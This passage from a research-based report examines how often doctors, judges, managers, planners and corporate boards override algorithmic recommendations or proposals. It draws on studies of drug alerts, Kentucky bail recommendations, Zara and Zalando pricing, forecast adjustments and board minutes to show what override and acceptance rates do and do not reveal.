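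A doctor and a pharmacist checked the drug pairs against reference databases. They classed overrides as inappropriate if the combination carried a serious risk, such as a sharp fall in blood pressure, and considered the other 338 overrides (68%) appropriate. A pharmacist then searched those patients' records to see whether the clinicians had done what they said they would. Each promised test had a deadline, such as three days for patients on methotrexate and two weeks for those on digoxin. If a clinician had written that the patient already tolerated the combination, the records had to show that the patient had taken the newer drug for at least five half-lives, long enough for it to build up in the body.

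Clinicians who had said they would monitor the patient did so in only 43 of 121 cases (36%). Across all 338 appropriate overrides, clinicians did what they had intended in 214. So 68% of overrides were good if the drug pair only had to be acceptable, but 43% were good if the clinician also had to follow through. The low monitoring rate is a reason to doubt the "will monitor" codes at the hospital in Medina, although hospital staff may monitor patients more routinely than primary care staff do.

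The experts' classification also seems to have depended on the reason the clinician picked. The study's counts imply that they classed every override marked "already tolerated" or "other" as appropriate, including 80 that the clinician didn't explain. The chart review found a possible reason in the notes for 70 of those 80, but the experts may have accepted some risky combinations because of the reason picked.

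In the 23 studies reviewed in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, the share of overrides that were appropriate varied widely by type of alert. This table gives the lowest and highest shares among the studies that reported each type separately. The review's abstract gives different figures for some types.

| Alert type | Lowest share appropriate | Highest share appropriate |
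|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 83% | 100% |
| Duplicate drug | 82% | 98% |
| Dose | 44% | 89% |
| Drug interaction | 0% | 84% |
| Kidney function | 12% | 88% |
| Drugs for older patients | 14% | 57% |

The review's range of 29.4% to 100% therefore reflects differences between alerts as much as differences between doctors. The 29.4% comes from alerts about doses for patients with weak kidneys, and the 100% from allergy alerts for outpatients. Doctors may have good reason to override many allergy alerts, such as the false opioid warnings at the Brigham.

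The criteria probably differ too. Two of the studies covered intensive care in overlapping months of 2016. Reviewers in one judged none of the overrides of drug-interaction alerts appropriate, while reviewers in the other judged 82% appropriate. The doctors are unlikely to have differed that much. Reviewers within a study usually agree closely, but this shows only that they apply the same criteria consistently. Studies may also leave out difficult cases. Park and colleagues, for example, excluded drug-interaction alerts and others that were hard to evaluate from their Seoul study.

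The pattern for allergies doesn't hold everywhere either. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) covers two Saudi hospitals where doctors overrode 95% of alerts. Reviewers judged overrides of drug-allergy alerts inappropriate more often than overrides of any other type of alert.

Five studies in the 23-study review checked whether patients came to harm, and all five found more harm after inappropriate overrides. The review cites 16.5 adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones, and links inappropriate overrides to longer stays in intensive care. This is good evidence that the reviewers' judgments reflect real differences in risk to patients, though they may have judged an override more harshly if they knew it had ended badly.

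Appropriate overrides can still precede many of the adverse events because they are more common. If 80 of every 100 overrides were appropriate, those rates would mean about 2.2 adverse events after the appropriate overrides and 3.3 after the 20 inappropriate ones, so about 40% of the adverse events would follow overrides that reviewers had judged appropriate.

### When discretion helps

The best argument for letting professionals override software is that they have information it lacks. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence of this at Georgia State University, where software flagged students at risk of falling behind. In a trial that began with the students who entered in 2016, five specially trained advisers worked with one group. The program raised the six-year graduation rate by 7%, but the trial couldn't separate the advisers' contribution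 from the software's.

Schechtman and colleagues analyzed the advisers' records for the first four years. They paired students who looked nearly identical in the university's data, then randomly swapped the advisers' actions within each pair. If the software's data explained everything the advisers did, the swapped actions should have predicted students' results about as well as the real ones. For five of the 20 types of action, the real actions predicted results better. These five types made up 67% of the advisers' actions, and Schechtman and colleagues estimate that this share was plausibly "expertly targeted".

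That estimate is probably too high, because it counts every action of a type that passed the test. One of the five types was recommending a schedule, which advisers did for most students. Students who ask about next semester's classes are likely to come back anyway, so the link between schedule advice and staying enrolled may have little to do with the adviser. Three other types were associated with worse results, perhaps because advisers took those actions when they spotted students in trouble.

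The advisers' notes are more persuasive than the 67% figure. One adviser scheduled classes close together for a student whose health condition made walking difficult. Another urged a student who wanted a "break" from math to take it anyway, because putting it off would have delayed the degree. Software that saw only grades and family finances couldn't have made these decisions. But the researchers had no record of the risk scores, so they couldn't tell when advisers disagreed with the software or who was right when they did.

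These advisers may have been able to use what they knew partly because they had time. Each had about 150 students, and together they held more than 5,000 meetings. Ten other institutions in the trial saw no significant gains, and many of them struggled to keep enough advisers. The mid-Atlantic judges, by contrast, made most of their decisions from a report before speaking to the defendant.

Discretion also helps more when the tool is poor. In Dane County, the PSA alone would have done worse than the judge. The mid-Atlantic tool was harder to outperform. Its designers had developed it from the city's own cases, and it ranked defendants almost as well as a modern machine-learning model. When Angelova and colleagues compared the judges with that model instead of the tool, the share of judges who did worse rose from 90% to 95%.

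The research on medical guidelines that Angelova and colleagues cite is also mixed. One study found that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medication less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more. Another found that most departures from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, weren't justified by measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment. Some experts have good reasons to depart from standard advice, but such cases may account for only a small share of departures.

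### What an override rate leaves out

Override rates had no clear relationship with performance among the mid-Atlantic judges, but the hiring managers who made more exceptions did worse. If a tool is poor enough, we would expect people who override it more to do better. We can't tell which of these situations applies from the override rate alone.

Suppose a tool makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and four professionals respond as follows:

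| Professional | Overrides | Appropriate overrides | Wrong decisions in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | None | 20 |
| Ben | 2 | 2 (100%) | 18 |
| Carla | 25 | 18 (72%) | 9 |
| Dev | 25 | 5 (20%) | 35 |

Carla and Dev override at the same rate, but Carla cuts the number of wrong decisions by more than half, while Dev nearly doubles it. Ben's overrides are all appropriate, but he accepts 18 of the 20 wrong recommendations. So neither the override rate nor the share of overrides that are appropriate is enough to judge how well someone uses the tool. The second measure leaves out the wrong recommendations that the person accepted.

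In this example, overrides reduce the number of wrong decisions only if more than half of them are appropriate. That threshold rises if a bad override does more harm than a needless acceptance. If wrongly dismissing a drug warning does five times as much harm as needlessly changing a prescription, overrides do more good than harm only if more than five in six (83%) are appropriate. The Boston clinicians' 68% would be well below that, even before counting the monitoring they didn't do.

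An override rate can also change while the quality of judgment stays the same. Albright finds the Kentucky results consistent with recommendations changing the personal consequences of a decision for the judge, so judges may follow a tool more often just because it protects them from blame. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges overrode release recommendations about 5 percentage points more often after hearing an unrelated violent case, though neither the tool nor the defendants' risk had changed.

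## Which design changes raise or lower acceptance?

Changing how a tool presents its recommendations can raise the acceptance rate without making anyone better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. Suppose doctors see 100 alerts, 20 of them relevant to the patient. Three changes might have these effects:

| | Relevant alerts accepted | Irrelevant alerts accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
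| Before any change | 10 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 18% |
| Hospital removes half of the irrelevant alerts | 10 of 20 | 4 of 40 | 23% |
| Alerts block the order | 18 of 20 | 60 of 80 | 78% |
| Alerts show useful patient data | 16 of 20 | 2 of 80 | 18% |

Letting alerts block orders raises acceptance the most, largely because doctors give in to irrelevant alerts. Adding patient data to alerts doesn't change the overall acceptance rate, but doctors accept more of the relevant alerts and fewer of the irrelevant ones. A hospital that compared only acceptance rates would miss this improvement.

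Field studies rarely separate relevant from irrelevant alerts like this, and few are randomized. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance* (Bittmann, Haefeli and Seidling, 2022) reviews what makes clinicians more or less likely to accept medication alerts. Only one of the alert-design studies it lists was a randomized trial. Most of the others compared acceptance before and after a change, or between alerts that already differed. Such studies often lack basic safeguards. In *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, only 12 of the 56 nonrandomized studies accounted for the time of year.

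### Ranking alerts by severity

A hospital can sort its drug alerts into tiers, so that alerts about the most dangerous combinations interrupt the doctor and minor ones appear as a line of text. Doctors can then give most of their attention to the top tier.

The most cited evidence is *Factors influencing alert acceptance* (Seidling, Phansalkar and colleagues, 2011), an analysis of 50,788 drug-interaction alerts. Clinicians were more likely to accept alerts with a higher severity level (odds ratio 1.74). If they accepted 20% of the alerts at one level, that ratio implies about 30% at the next. But clinicians may have accepted the severe alerts because the interactions were more dangerous, and might have done the same if the alerts hadn't been ranked. The association doesn't show how much a hospital would gain by introducing severity levels.

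In the same analysis, acceptance was more strongly associated with how well the software displayed the alert, including its color and shape. The odds ratio was 4.75, which is the difference between 20% and 54% acceptance, for example. However, acceptance ranged from 18% to 47% between sites, and sites with better displays may have differed in other ways.

Before-and-after studies also favor ranking, but they often tested several changes at once. In one hospital, doctors' acceptance of alerts while prescribing quadrupled after staff revised the tiers, improved the display and tailored the alerts to patients. The increase probably wasn't due to fewer alerts, since the study counted 1,087 before the changes and 2,630 after. However, the study can't show how much of the increase came from the tiers.

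If the hospital ranks a dangerous combination in a low tier, doctors who have learned to trust the tiers are more likely to miss it.

### Removing low-value alerts

A few alerts can cause a large share of overrides. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* examined about 1,500 different alerts that interrupted hospital staff at Mayo Clinic between January and June 2023. Eleven of them produced nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode these 11 about 95% of the time and the rest 75% of the time. By these figures, switching off the 11 would remove about 44% of the interruptions and lower the override rate from about 84% to 75%, even if staff responded to the remaining alerts as before.

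Mayo couldn't switch them all off, because four of the eight whose numbers were stable existed to meet regulatory requirements, such as assessing patients' needs before discharge.

Removing alerts can also eliminate some that doctors would have accepted. Bittmann and colleagues' review includes a hospital that suppressed drug-interaction alerts of intermediate severity. Acceptance rose from 2.1% of 19,217 alerts to 3.9% of 4,461, but the number of accepted alerts fell from about 400 to 170. If the two periods were equally long, the hospital lost about 230 alerts that doctors would have accepted and spared them roughly 14,500 that they would have overridden. That may well be a good trade, depending on what those 230 alerts would have prevented.

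Acceptance can be low even when alerts are rare. One hospital interrupted prescribers for only three kinds of problem, which came up in 468 prescribing sessions over 53 months. Prescribers accepted 86% of warnings about drugs that patients shouldn't combine with simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, but only 25% of warnings about drugs that may be unsuitable for people over 65. Alert fatigue probably doesn't explain the gap, since each prescriber would rarely have seen either warning.

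### Adding patient context

Some drug combinations raise potassium in the blood, which can cause a dangerous heart rhythm. The risk depends partly on the patient's current potassium level. Software can show or suppress an alert based on a recent blood test, or it can include the result in the alert and let the doctor decide.

After one hospital in the review began using patients' blood test results to filter potassium alerts, the number of alerts fell from 1,461 to 89 and acceptance rose from 24% to 88%. The software was now doing most of the screening that doctors had done, so the higher rate doesn't show that their judgment improved. Accepted alerts fell from about 356 to 78. Many of the earlier acceptances may have been unnecessary changes for patients with normal potassium, or the filter may have hidden alerts for some patients whose potassium rose later. The hospital would need to compare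 patients' later blood tests to find out.

In the review's one randomized trial of alert design, some primary-care doctors saw the patient's potassium level in the alert for six months, while others saw the ordinary version. Across both groups, doctors accepted 16% of 2,140 alerts. Acceptance fell when the alert showed certain potassium levels, but the review describes these as low in one place and as associated with high potassium in another. If the levels were low, the fall would suggest good judgment, because the drugs pose less risk to those patients, but if they were high, it would be dangerous.

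*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* found that alerts using laboratory results improved prescribing in 9 of 11 studies, including two of the three randomized trials. Drug-interaction alerts improved it in only 5 of 10. The two groups of studies covered different drugs and hospitals, but the difference in results fits the idea that alerts work better when they take the patient's condition into account.

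However, filtering warnings by patient context depends on the quality of the patient's record. A filter that treats a missing result as normal would hide the warning for a patient without a recent potassium test, who may need it most.

### Sending the alert to someone else

An alert can be correct but reach someone who can't act on it. At Mayo, doctors got a reminder that a patient's allergies were unverified if they placed an order before a nurse or pharmacist had finished checking them. Staff overrode 98% of these reminders.

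Mayo also had an alert for patients who weren't under the right isolation precautions for an infection. It originally helped infection-control staff monitor patients, but the hospital later changed it to interrupt nurses and doctors. Overrides rose sharply in April 2023, around the time the hospital ended universal masking. Infection-control staff could have reviewed the whole group of patients at once, but each nurse saw another interruption about a policy that had just changed.

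There is less evidence that sending the same alert to a different professional leads to better decisions. In one study in Bittmann and colleagues' review, acceptance of kidney-dosing alerts was higher when pharmacists were involved and gave guidance. But pharmacists, like doctors, overrode more than 90% of two common types of alert about very severe interactions. If an alert lacks the context to be useful, changing who receives it won't help much. Rerouting can also delay a response, because the pharmacist may have to find the doctor before anyone can change the order.

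### Requiring a reason

Having to give a reason makes an override slower and might prompt the doctor to reconsider. The closest randomized test concerned the blood thinner warfarin and anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, which together increase the risk of bleeding. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) compared an alert that doctors had to answer with a commercial one that they could ignore. The alert that required an answer did no better. Answering an alert doesn't necessarily mean explaining an override, but the result gives hospitals little reason to expect much from requiring a response.

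The reasons staff give for rejecting a recommendation are useful only if someone checks them. The Boston clinicians who promised to monitor their patients did so in about a third of cases, and requiring clinicians to pick a reason from a menu doesn't make that promise more reliable. In public offices that require reasons only for rejections, the extra work may push staff toward accepting recommendations.

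### Blocking the order

The same team's other trial, which ran at two Philadelphia hospitals from August 2006 to February 2007, tested an alert that was nearly a hard stop. The alert appeared when a clinician tried to combine warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients on warfarin (Strom and Schinnar 2011, *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*).

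The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians either to receive the alert or to continue the existing practice, in which a pharmacist phoned to warn them. The alert said the drug combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. Clinicians could cancel one of the drugs, phone the pharmacy for an exception, or continue without a call by recording that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. They used this last option for only seven alerts.

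The researchers counted a success if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within 10 minutes. This happened after 57% of the 194 alerts in the group with the block, compared with 13.5% of the 148 occasions when the alert would have appeared in the other group. Strom and Schinnar say that clinicians with the block were 88% less likely to reorder, but 88% is the reduction in the odds. The share of cases in which clinicians reordered was about half as large with the block, at 43% compared with 86.5%. The comparison may understate the value of the pharmacists' calls, since a pharmacist could have phoned after the 10 minutes.

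The block worked best in the first three months and then steadily became less effective, though the two groups still differed at the end. Clinicians may have learned to get around it, or the novelty may have worn off.

The hospital's ethics board stopped the trial early because the block had disrupted the treatment of four patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, didn't get it as a preventive treatment. The other two got their warfarin one day and three days late. Penn Medicine reported that none of the four was harmed. The 194 alerts involved 52 patients, so if the four were among them, the block disrupted treatment for about one patient in 13.

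The board had originally questioned whether the trial was ethical, because it was sure the alert would work and worried about denying it to the other group. Strom and Schinnar couldn't say whether the benefits outweighed the harms, since nobody had checked how many patients who got both drugs later bled. But the trial does show that a block can stop orders that patients need, even when the software offers a way around it.

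### Kentucky's release recommendation

Defaults are a gentler way to favor one decision, because people can still choose another. In June 2011, a Kentucky law, House Bill 463, recommended release without money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Albright studied about 131,000 first bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013, a period when the scoring formula stayed the same.

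A pretrial officer scored the defendant from 0 to 24 and phoned a judge, who usually decided within a few minutes. Scores up to 13 counted as low or moderate risk. Officers could originally choose whether to tell judges the risk level. A new law required them to mention it and required judges to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, though "flight risk" was enough.

The law set a far more lenient standard than judges had been using. It recommended release without money bail for 90% of defendants, while judges had previously granted it to 32%. To match the judges' existing practice, the law would have had to recommend it only for scores below 4, instead of below 14.

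The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31% to about 46%, so judges overrode the recommendation in about 54% of cases. They overrode it more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score.

The law had much less effect on how many people left jail. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), full compliance would have raised the release rate by 37 percentage points, but it rose by 4. Changing the bail decision doesn't always change who is released, because some defendants who no longer had to post bail would have paid it and gone home anyway.

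The effect also faded as judges gradually returned to their earlier habits, according to a 2018 finding by Megan Stevenson, who first studied the law. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* reports that judges were still setting money bail in nearly 60% of cases some years later. Release rates also varied widely by county. In 2018, 17% of defendants in Boyd County were granted release without financial conditions, compared with 65% in neighboring Lawrence County, *Justice on a Budget* reports.

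Kentucky later took some decisions away from judges through a program that automatically released people arrested for low-level offenses. Albright (2025) found in *No Money Bail, No Problems?* that the program cut total hours in detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, while the increase in rearrests was small and not statistically significant. Automatic release prevents judges from gradually returning to old habits, but it also prevents them from catching cases where release is a mistake.

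### What the word "recommended" adds

Kentucky also offers some of the best field evidence that a recommendation can change decisions when the prediction behind it stays the same. Albright compared defendants on either side of the cutoff:

1. After the law, defendants just below the cutoff were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it.
2. Before the law, the gap at the same point was already 6.5 points, because judges heard "moderate" instead of "high" and fewer of these defendants had felony convictions.
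3. The difference of 6.2 points is an estimate of what the recommendation added.

But the law also made officers mention the risk level, so part of the 6.2 points could come from judges who hadn't heard it before. To check this, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changed but the recommendation didn't. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% puts the recommendation's effect between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Just above the cutoff, 16% of defendants avoided money bail, so an effect of that size is the 30–40% increase that Albright reports for close cases.

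Recommendations also affected decisions when the risk was obvious. Among people arrested for misdemeanors who had no risk factors, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 66%. Judges could hardly have learned anything new from hearing that such a defendant was low-risk. This fits Albright's explanation that recommendations protect judges from blame, which Kentucky judges could shift to the legislature.

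That explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't isolate the effect of the word "recommended". The advice came from a state law, and judges had to give a reason for departing from it. A software company that labels one option "recommended" has no such authority. Judges may also have learned from the law that legislators considered a moderate risk low enough for release. The data cover less than three months before the law, which makes the earlier gap less certain.

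Albright also cites David Hausman's study of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, in which release rates fell by half after the agency's software stopped recommending release. The risk predictions changed at the same time, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated.

### Better judgment or just more agreement?

Incorrect recommendations can still influence people. A 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, which Albright cites, examined cases in which someone had miscalculated the sentence that official guidelines recommended. These errors affected the sentences judges gave, even though the judges had the other facts of the case in front of them.

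Pressure on the decision-maker can also raise acceptance without improving decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that, just before a vote, judges facing reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their acceptance rate returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct before trial barely changed, so the extra agreement seems to have protected the judges more than the public.

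On this evidence, the design changes differ in how likely they are to help people tell good recommendations from bad ones:

| Change | Effect on acceptance | Effect on telling good from bad |
|---|---|---|
| Severity tiers | Probably raise it for the top tier | Could help if the ranking is accurate |
| Removing alerts | Raises the rate almost automatically | Helps only if people use the freed attention well |
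| Patient context | Large rise when it filters alerts, unclear when it only shows data | Most likely to help |
| Another recipient | Probably raises it if that person can act | Could help if that person knows more |
| Required reason | Little or none in the closest trial | No good evidence that it helps |
| Hard stop | Large rise | Doesn't help, and can block good decisions |
| Recommendation or default | Moderate rise that may fade | No evidence that it helps |

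The judgments in the last column are mostly inferred from how each change works, because these studies didn't measure acceptance of good and bad recommendations separately. A hospital could measure both by randomly giving doctors one of two versions of an alert. Reviewers who didn't know which version the doctor saw, or how the doctor responded, would then decide whether each alert had been relevant. To test a filter, they would also need to review the alerts it hid.

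## How often do managers and boards reject what is put before them?

Managers who set prices or plan stock often override software. In winter 2010, managers at the fashion retailer Zara rejected about four in ten price recommendations in countries where the company owned the stores, and more than half in countries with franchises. Boards of directors rarely vote against proposals. At 11 Israeli companies, boards wholly or partly opposed the chief executive's proposal in about one in 40 decisions. But boards can get a proposal changed before the vote, an option managers don't have with software, which they can only override.

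### Price recommendations at Zara

Zara ends each season with a clearance sale of 10 to 12 weeks. One manager per country decides every week which prices to cut and by how much. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studies how these managers responded to software that forecast demand and recommended the prices that would bring in the most revenue. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the software raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Zara left the final decision to the managers and expected them to follow the recommendations voluntarily.

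In winter 2010, before Zara made any changes to encourage acceptance, managers in 56 countries responded as follows:

| Manager's decision | Company-owned stores | Franchises |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Set a lower price | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Set a higher price | 16.4% | 15.1% |

Managers' pay rose with the revenue they generated, which the software also maximized, so conflicting incentives don't explain the overrides well. Managers seem to have kept following an old rule of thumb of cutting a price if the stock would otherwise outlast the sale. The software sometimes recommended leaving stock unsold, because a deeper discount would have brought in less money overall. For each extra week the stock would take to sell, the chance of an override was about one percentage point higher.

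The acceptance rates are hard to interpret without a baseline. The median price cut the software recommended was zero, so a manager who never cut a price would have matched at least half of its recommendations, which is more than the franchise managers matched. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca also couldn't tell whether managers who followed a recommendation already had that price in mind.

For each additional price category in a product group, managers of company-owned stores were 2.6 percentage points more likely to override the software, while franchise managers were 1.5 points less likely. With more prices to set, some busy managers apparently fell back on their old rule and others let the software decide.

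In summer 2011, Zara changed the screen to show managers how much revenue they had earned relative to the value of their initial stock. This had no significant effect on acceptance. In summer 2012, Zara added each manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year, and franchise managers' acceptance rose by 9 to 10 points relative to other managers'.

This is promising evidence that people follow software more when they can see what it is meant to achieve. But every country got the new screen at the same time, so the comparison group saw it too. Acceptance rose 15 points among the franchise managers who had accepted least and fell about 5 points among those who had accepted most. Some of this narrowing would probably have happened anyway, because an unusually high or low rate in one season tends to be followed by a more typical one. Revenue also improved between 2010 and 2013, though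 the interface may not have been the only cause.

### When the manager does nothing

A manager who does nothing rejects the recommendation in some pricing systems and accepts it in others. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2022), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, examined about 14 months of prices at nine European hotels. An outside company's algorithm recommended a price for each room type and arrival date. The manager could copy it with one click, open other screens to enter a different price, or leave the old price in place.

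When managers changed a price, they copied the recommendation 84% of the time. But they changed each price only about once a month, while the recommendation changed about four times as often, so they copied roughly one in five of all new recommendations (84% of a quarter). They may never have seen many of the others, since they didn't necessarily log in every day.

Garcia and colleagues estimate that letting the algorithm set prices directly would reduce the hotels' losses from mispricing by 8% to 35%. About 80% of the gain would come from changing prices more often, and a small part from better recommendations. These estimates come from a model of the managers' behavior, not a trial.

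The model also implies that the algorithm exaggerated its recommended price changes by about 20% so that busy managers would act on them. Managers who set prices by hand seem to have allowed for this, moving the price by an average of 0.72% for every 1% change in the recommendation. The exaggeration is an inference, but if designers make a tool's advice more dramatic because users ignore it, the acceptance rate could rise while the advice gets worse.

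At Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets the price unless a manager intervenes. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports that human prices made up about 7% of daily price observations and 15% of revenue. An average product category has about 39,000 products, and its managers pick out the ones where they think they can improve on the algorithm, so we can't assume that they reviewed and accepted the other 93% of prices.

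A second group of managers then approves these overrides for each country, in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check whether the overall level of discounts fits the country's business limits, not whether each price makes sense. Senior executives probably work more like these approvers than like the category managers. In a log of individual prices, one batch approval can appear as thousands of acceptances, although the approver made only one decision.

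Zalando ran two randomized trials in which it blocked overrides. The first covered about 32,000 products in 12 countries and included only overrides that a company formula predicted would do relatively badly. Blocking those raised profits. The second covered 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked all overrides. Revenue fell and profits didn't change significantly.

Also in the second trial, the overrides predicted to do well increased profits. So the average effect was near zero because helpful and harmful overrides roughly cancelled out, and the company could partly tell them apart in advance. One weakness of the category managers' prices was that they set the same discount in every country, whereas the algorithm could vary it. The managers' advantage was that they followed fashion closely and could notice a trend before it appeared in the sales data.

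### Old products and new ones

In a field experiment at a car-parts retailer, software identified products to remove from stores, and merchants could decide to keep them. The company followed the software in a randomly chosen group of stores and the merchants in the rest. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) found, in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, that the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. The overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing, but lowered it for mature and declining ones.

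This makes sense if software needs a long sales history to predict well. A merchant may know that a part fits a car model that will soon need repairs, while the software has only a few months of weak sales data. For an old product, the software has a long history to use, and the merchant may be reluctant to drop the product.

*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* describes a similar pattern at a large retailer. Managers improved forecasts by overriding the software when past data were limited or conditions were uncertain, but made them worse when they gave in to pressure from others with a stake in the decision. Executives often face limited data and pressure together, since a new product or an acquisition has little history and many people who want it to go ahead. The hiring managers who overrode a job test could also use private knowledge, but they mostly made worse choices.

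### Planners who adjust forecasts

Companies use sales forecasts to decide how much to make and stock. Software usually produces the first version, which a planner can keep or change. A forecast doesn't directly recommend an action, but changing one is much like overriding a recommendation.

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four British companies. Planners at a food manufacturer changed 91% of the software's forecasts, while those at a retailer changed about 8%. The retailer's planners may not have trusted their software more, since four of them had over 26,000 forecasts to make between them each week, and even at 8% each planner changed about 500.

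Fildes and Goodwin put the overall rate at 75%. This can hardly be a simple average of the four companies, because two of them had rates of 91% and 8%, and the average would be below 75% even if the other two had changed every forecast. The figure presumably gives more weight to some companies or leaves out the retailer.

In the three companies other than the retailer, planners' changes to the software's forecasts reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. The benefit came mainly from large changes and from downward ones. Planners apparently made large changes only when they had a good reason, whereas many small ones were little more than tinkering. More than a third of the upward changes were in the wrong direction, because sales turned out lower than the software had forecast. Making only the downward changes would have reduced the error by more than 20 points.

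Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, encouraged by enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing. Their later article with colleagues, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), confirms that small changes often made forecasts worse and that upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones.

At the retailer, upward changes raised the average error from 32% to 65%. But the software forecast the most likely level of sales, while the planners were often estimating how much stock would be enough to avoid running out, which is a higher figure. Comparing their figures with actual sales was therefore unfair to them. The figures were still a problem for the company, because other managers could have mistaken them for ordinary forecasts.

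More recent evidence is less favorable to planners. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' changes typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of products. There was little evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked, and they often seemed to respond to irrelevant cues. Large downward changes were still the most useful.

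Some planners made their changes in meetings, which are closer to how executives decide. The pharmaceutical company in the 2007 study held 17 forecast reviews a month, taking about 80 hours of staff time. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people at such meetings change more of the forecasts they see early, then get tired and accept the rest. This is only an anecdote, but it resembles the fall in rejections among Claude Code testers who had already answered many prompts. A company could easily test for this pattern by varying the order of the agenda.

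### Inside the boardroom

Board minutes are usually secret, but Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011) obtained a year of them from each of 11 Israeli companies, covering 2007 to 2009, for *What do Boards Really Do?* The state owned nine of the companies outright and about half of the other two. The minutes cover 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings and record what each person said. They contain 2,459 decisions and updates, though the paper gives the number of decisions as 1,422 in one place and 1,037 in another.

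In the study *What do boards really do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013), boards voted against management's proposal in 0.9% of decisions and only partly in line with it in another 1.5%. Disagreement occurred in 1% of decisions on business matters and 4.5% of those on staffing and pay. Management gave the board only one option in 99% of cases. The published version reports that boards disagreed with the CEO 2.5% of the time. The working paper's summary puts this at 3.3%, but its main text uses that figure for votes that weren't unanimous.

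The boards look much more active if other responses count too. Directors asked for more information or a later update on 8% of the issues they discussed, ranging from 1% to 21% across companies. They took an initiative on 8.1% of issues, such as revising the details of a lease or rewriting the policy on who got a company car. These categories can overlap. Boards did at least one of these things, or voted differently from what the CEO wanted, on 19% of issues and in 63% of meetings.

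A vote to approve can reveal little about how closely a board examined a proposal. Two CEOs each asked their board to approve a costly early-retirement plan, and both votes count as acceptances. One board accepted a single total for the cost, without hearing the assumptions behind it, and approved the plan almost immediately. The other got a detailed breakdown but still asked which employees would qualify and whom the company would hire to replace them, and approved the plan only at the next meeting.

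A CEO can also revise or drop a proposal before the board votes. Suppose a CEO drafts 100 proposals, drops 10 after sounding out directors, and revises 15 others to meet their objections. If the board then rejects two of the remaining 90, the rejection rate in the minutes is about 2%, although directors influenced the outcome of 27 proposals. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach found that directors often disagreed during discussion but voted with the majority. Minutes also omit private conversations and proposals that the CEO expected to fail and never made.

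Boards rejected a much smaller share of proposals than programmers did of Claude Code's plans, perhaps partly because a director can ask the CEO to change one part of a proposal and then vote yes.

A high approval rate can also hide a lack of control. One CEO chose a new strategic partner for the company and presented the choice to the board as an update. The board voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later. In another company, directors wanted large cuts to the annual budget, but the CEO said he regarded their intervention as close to a vote of no confidence. The directors then approved his original budget. Unlike overriding pricing software, rejecting a CEO's proposal can damage a working relationship.

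These boards may have been more passive than most. Government ministers appointed the directors, who earned only about $185 to $350 per meeting. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect directors with more money at stake to be more active. But the broad pattern is consistent with interviews at large American companies, where directors also tried to avoid open confrontation with the CEO.

### Investors and proxy advisers

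Shareholders also approve most of what companies put before them. In the year to June 2025, directors of the large American companies in the S&P 500 received 96.3% support on average, according to the governance software company Diligent. The asset manager BlackRock supported 98.7% of proposals to re-elect directors.

Large investors vote at thousands of company meetings a year, and many pay a proxy adviser to research the proposals and recommend how to vote. The two largest advisers are Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis. Advisers support most directors, so cases where an adviser recommends voting against management are more informative.

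An investor may vote as an adviser recommends because both object to the same thing, such as a director who rarely attends meetings. *The Power of Proxy Advisors* (Choi, Fisch and Kahan, 2010) found that the apparent effect of a recommendation from the proxy adviser ISS shrank greatly after accounting for facts about the company and the director that investors care about. It estimated that the recommendation itself moved 6% to 10% of votes.

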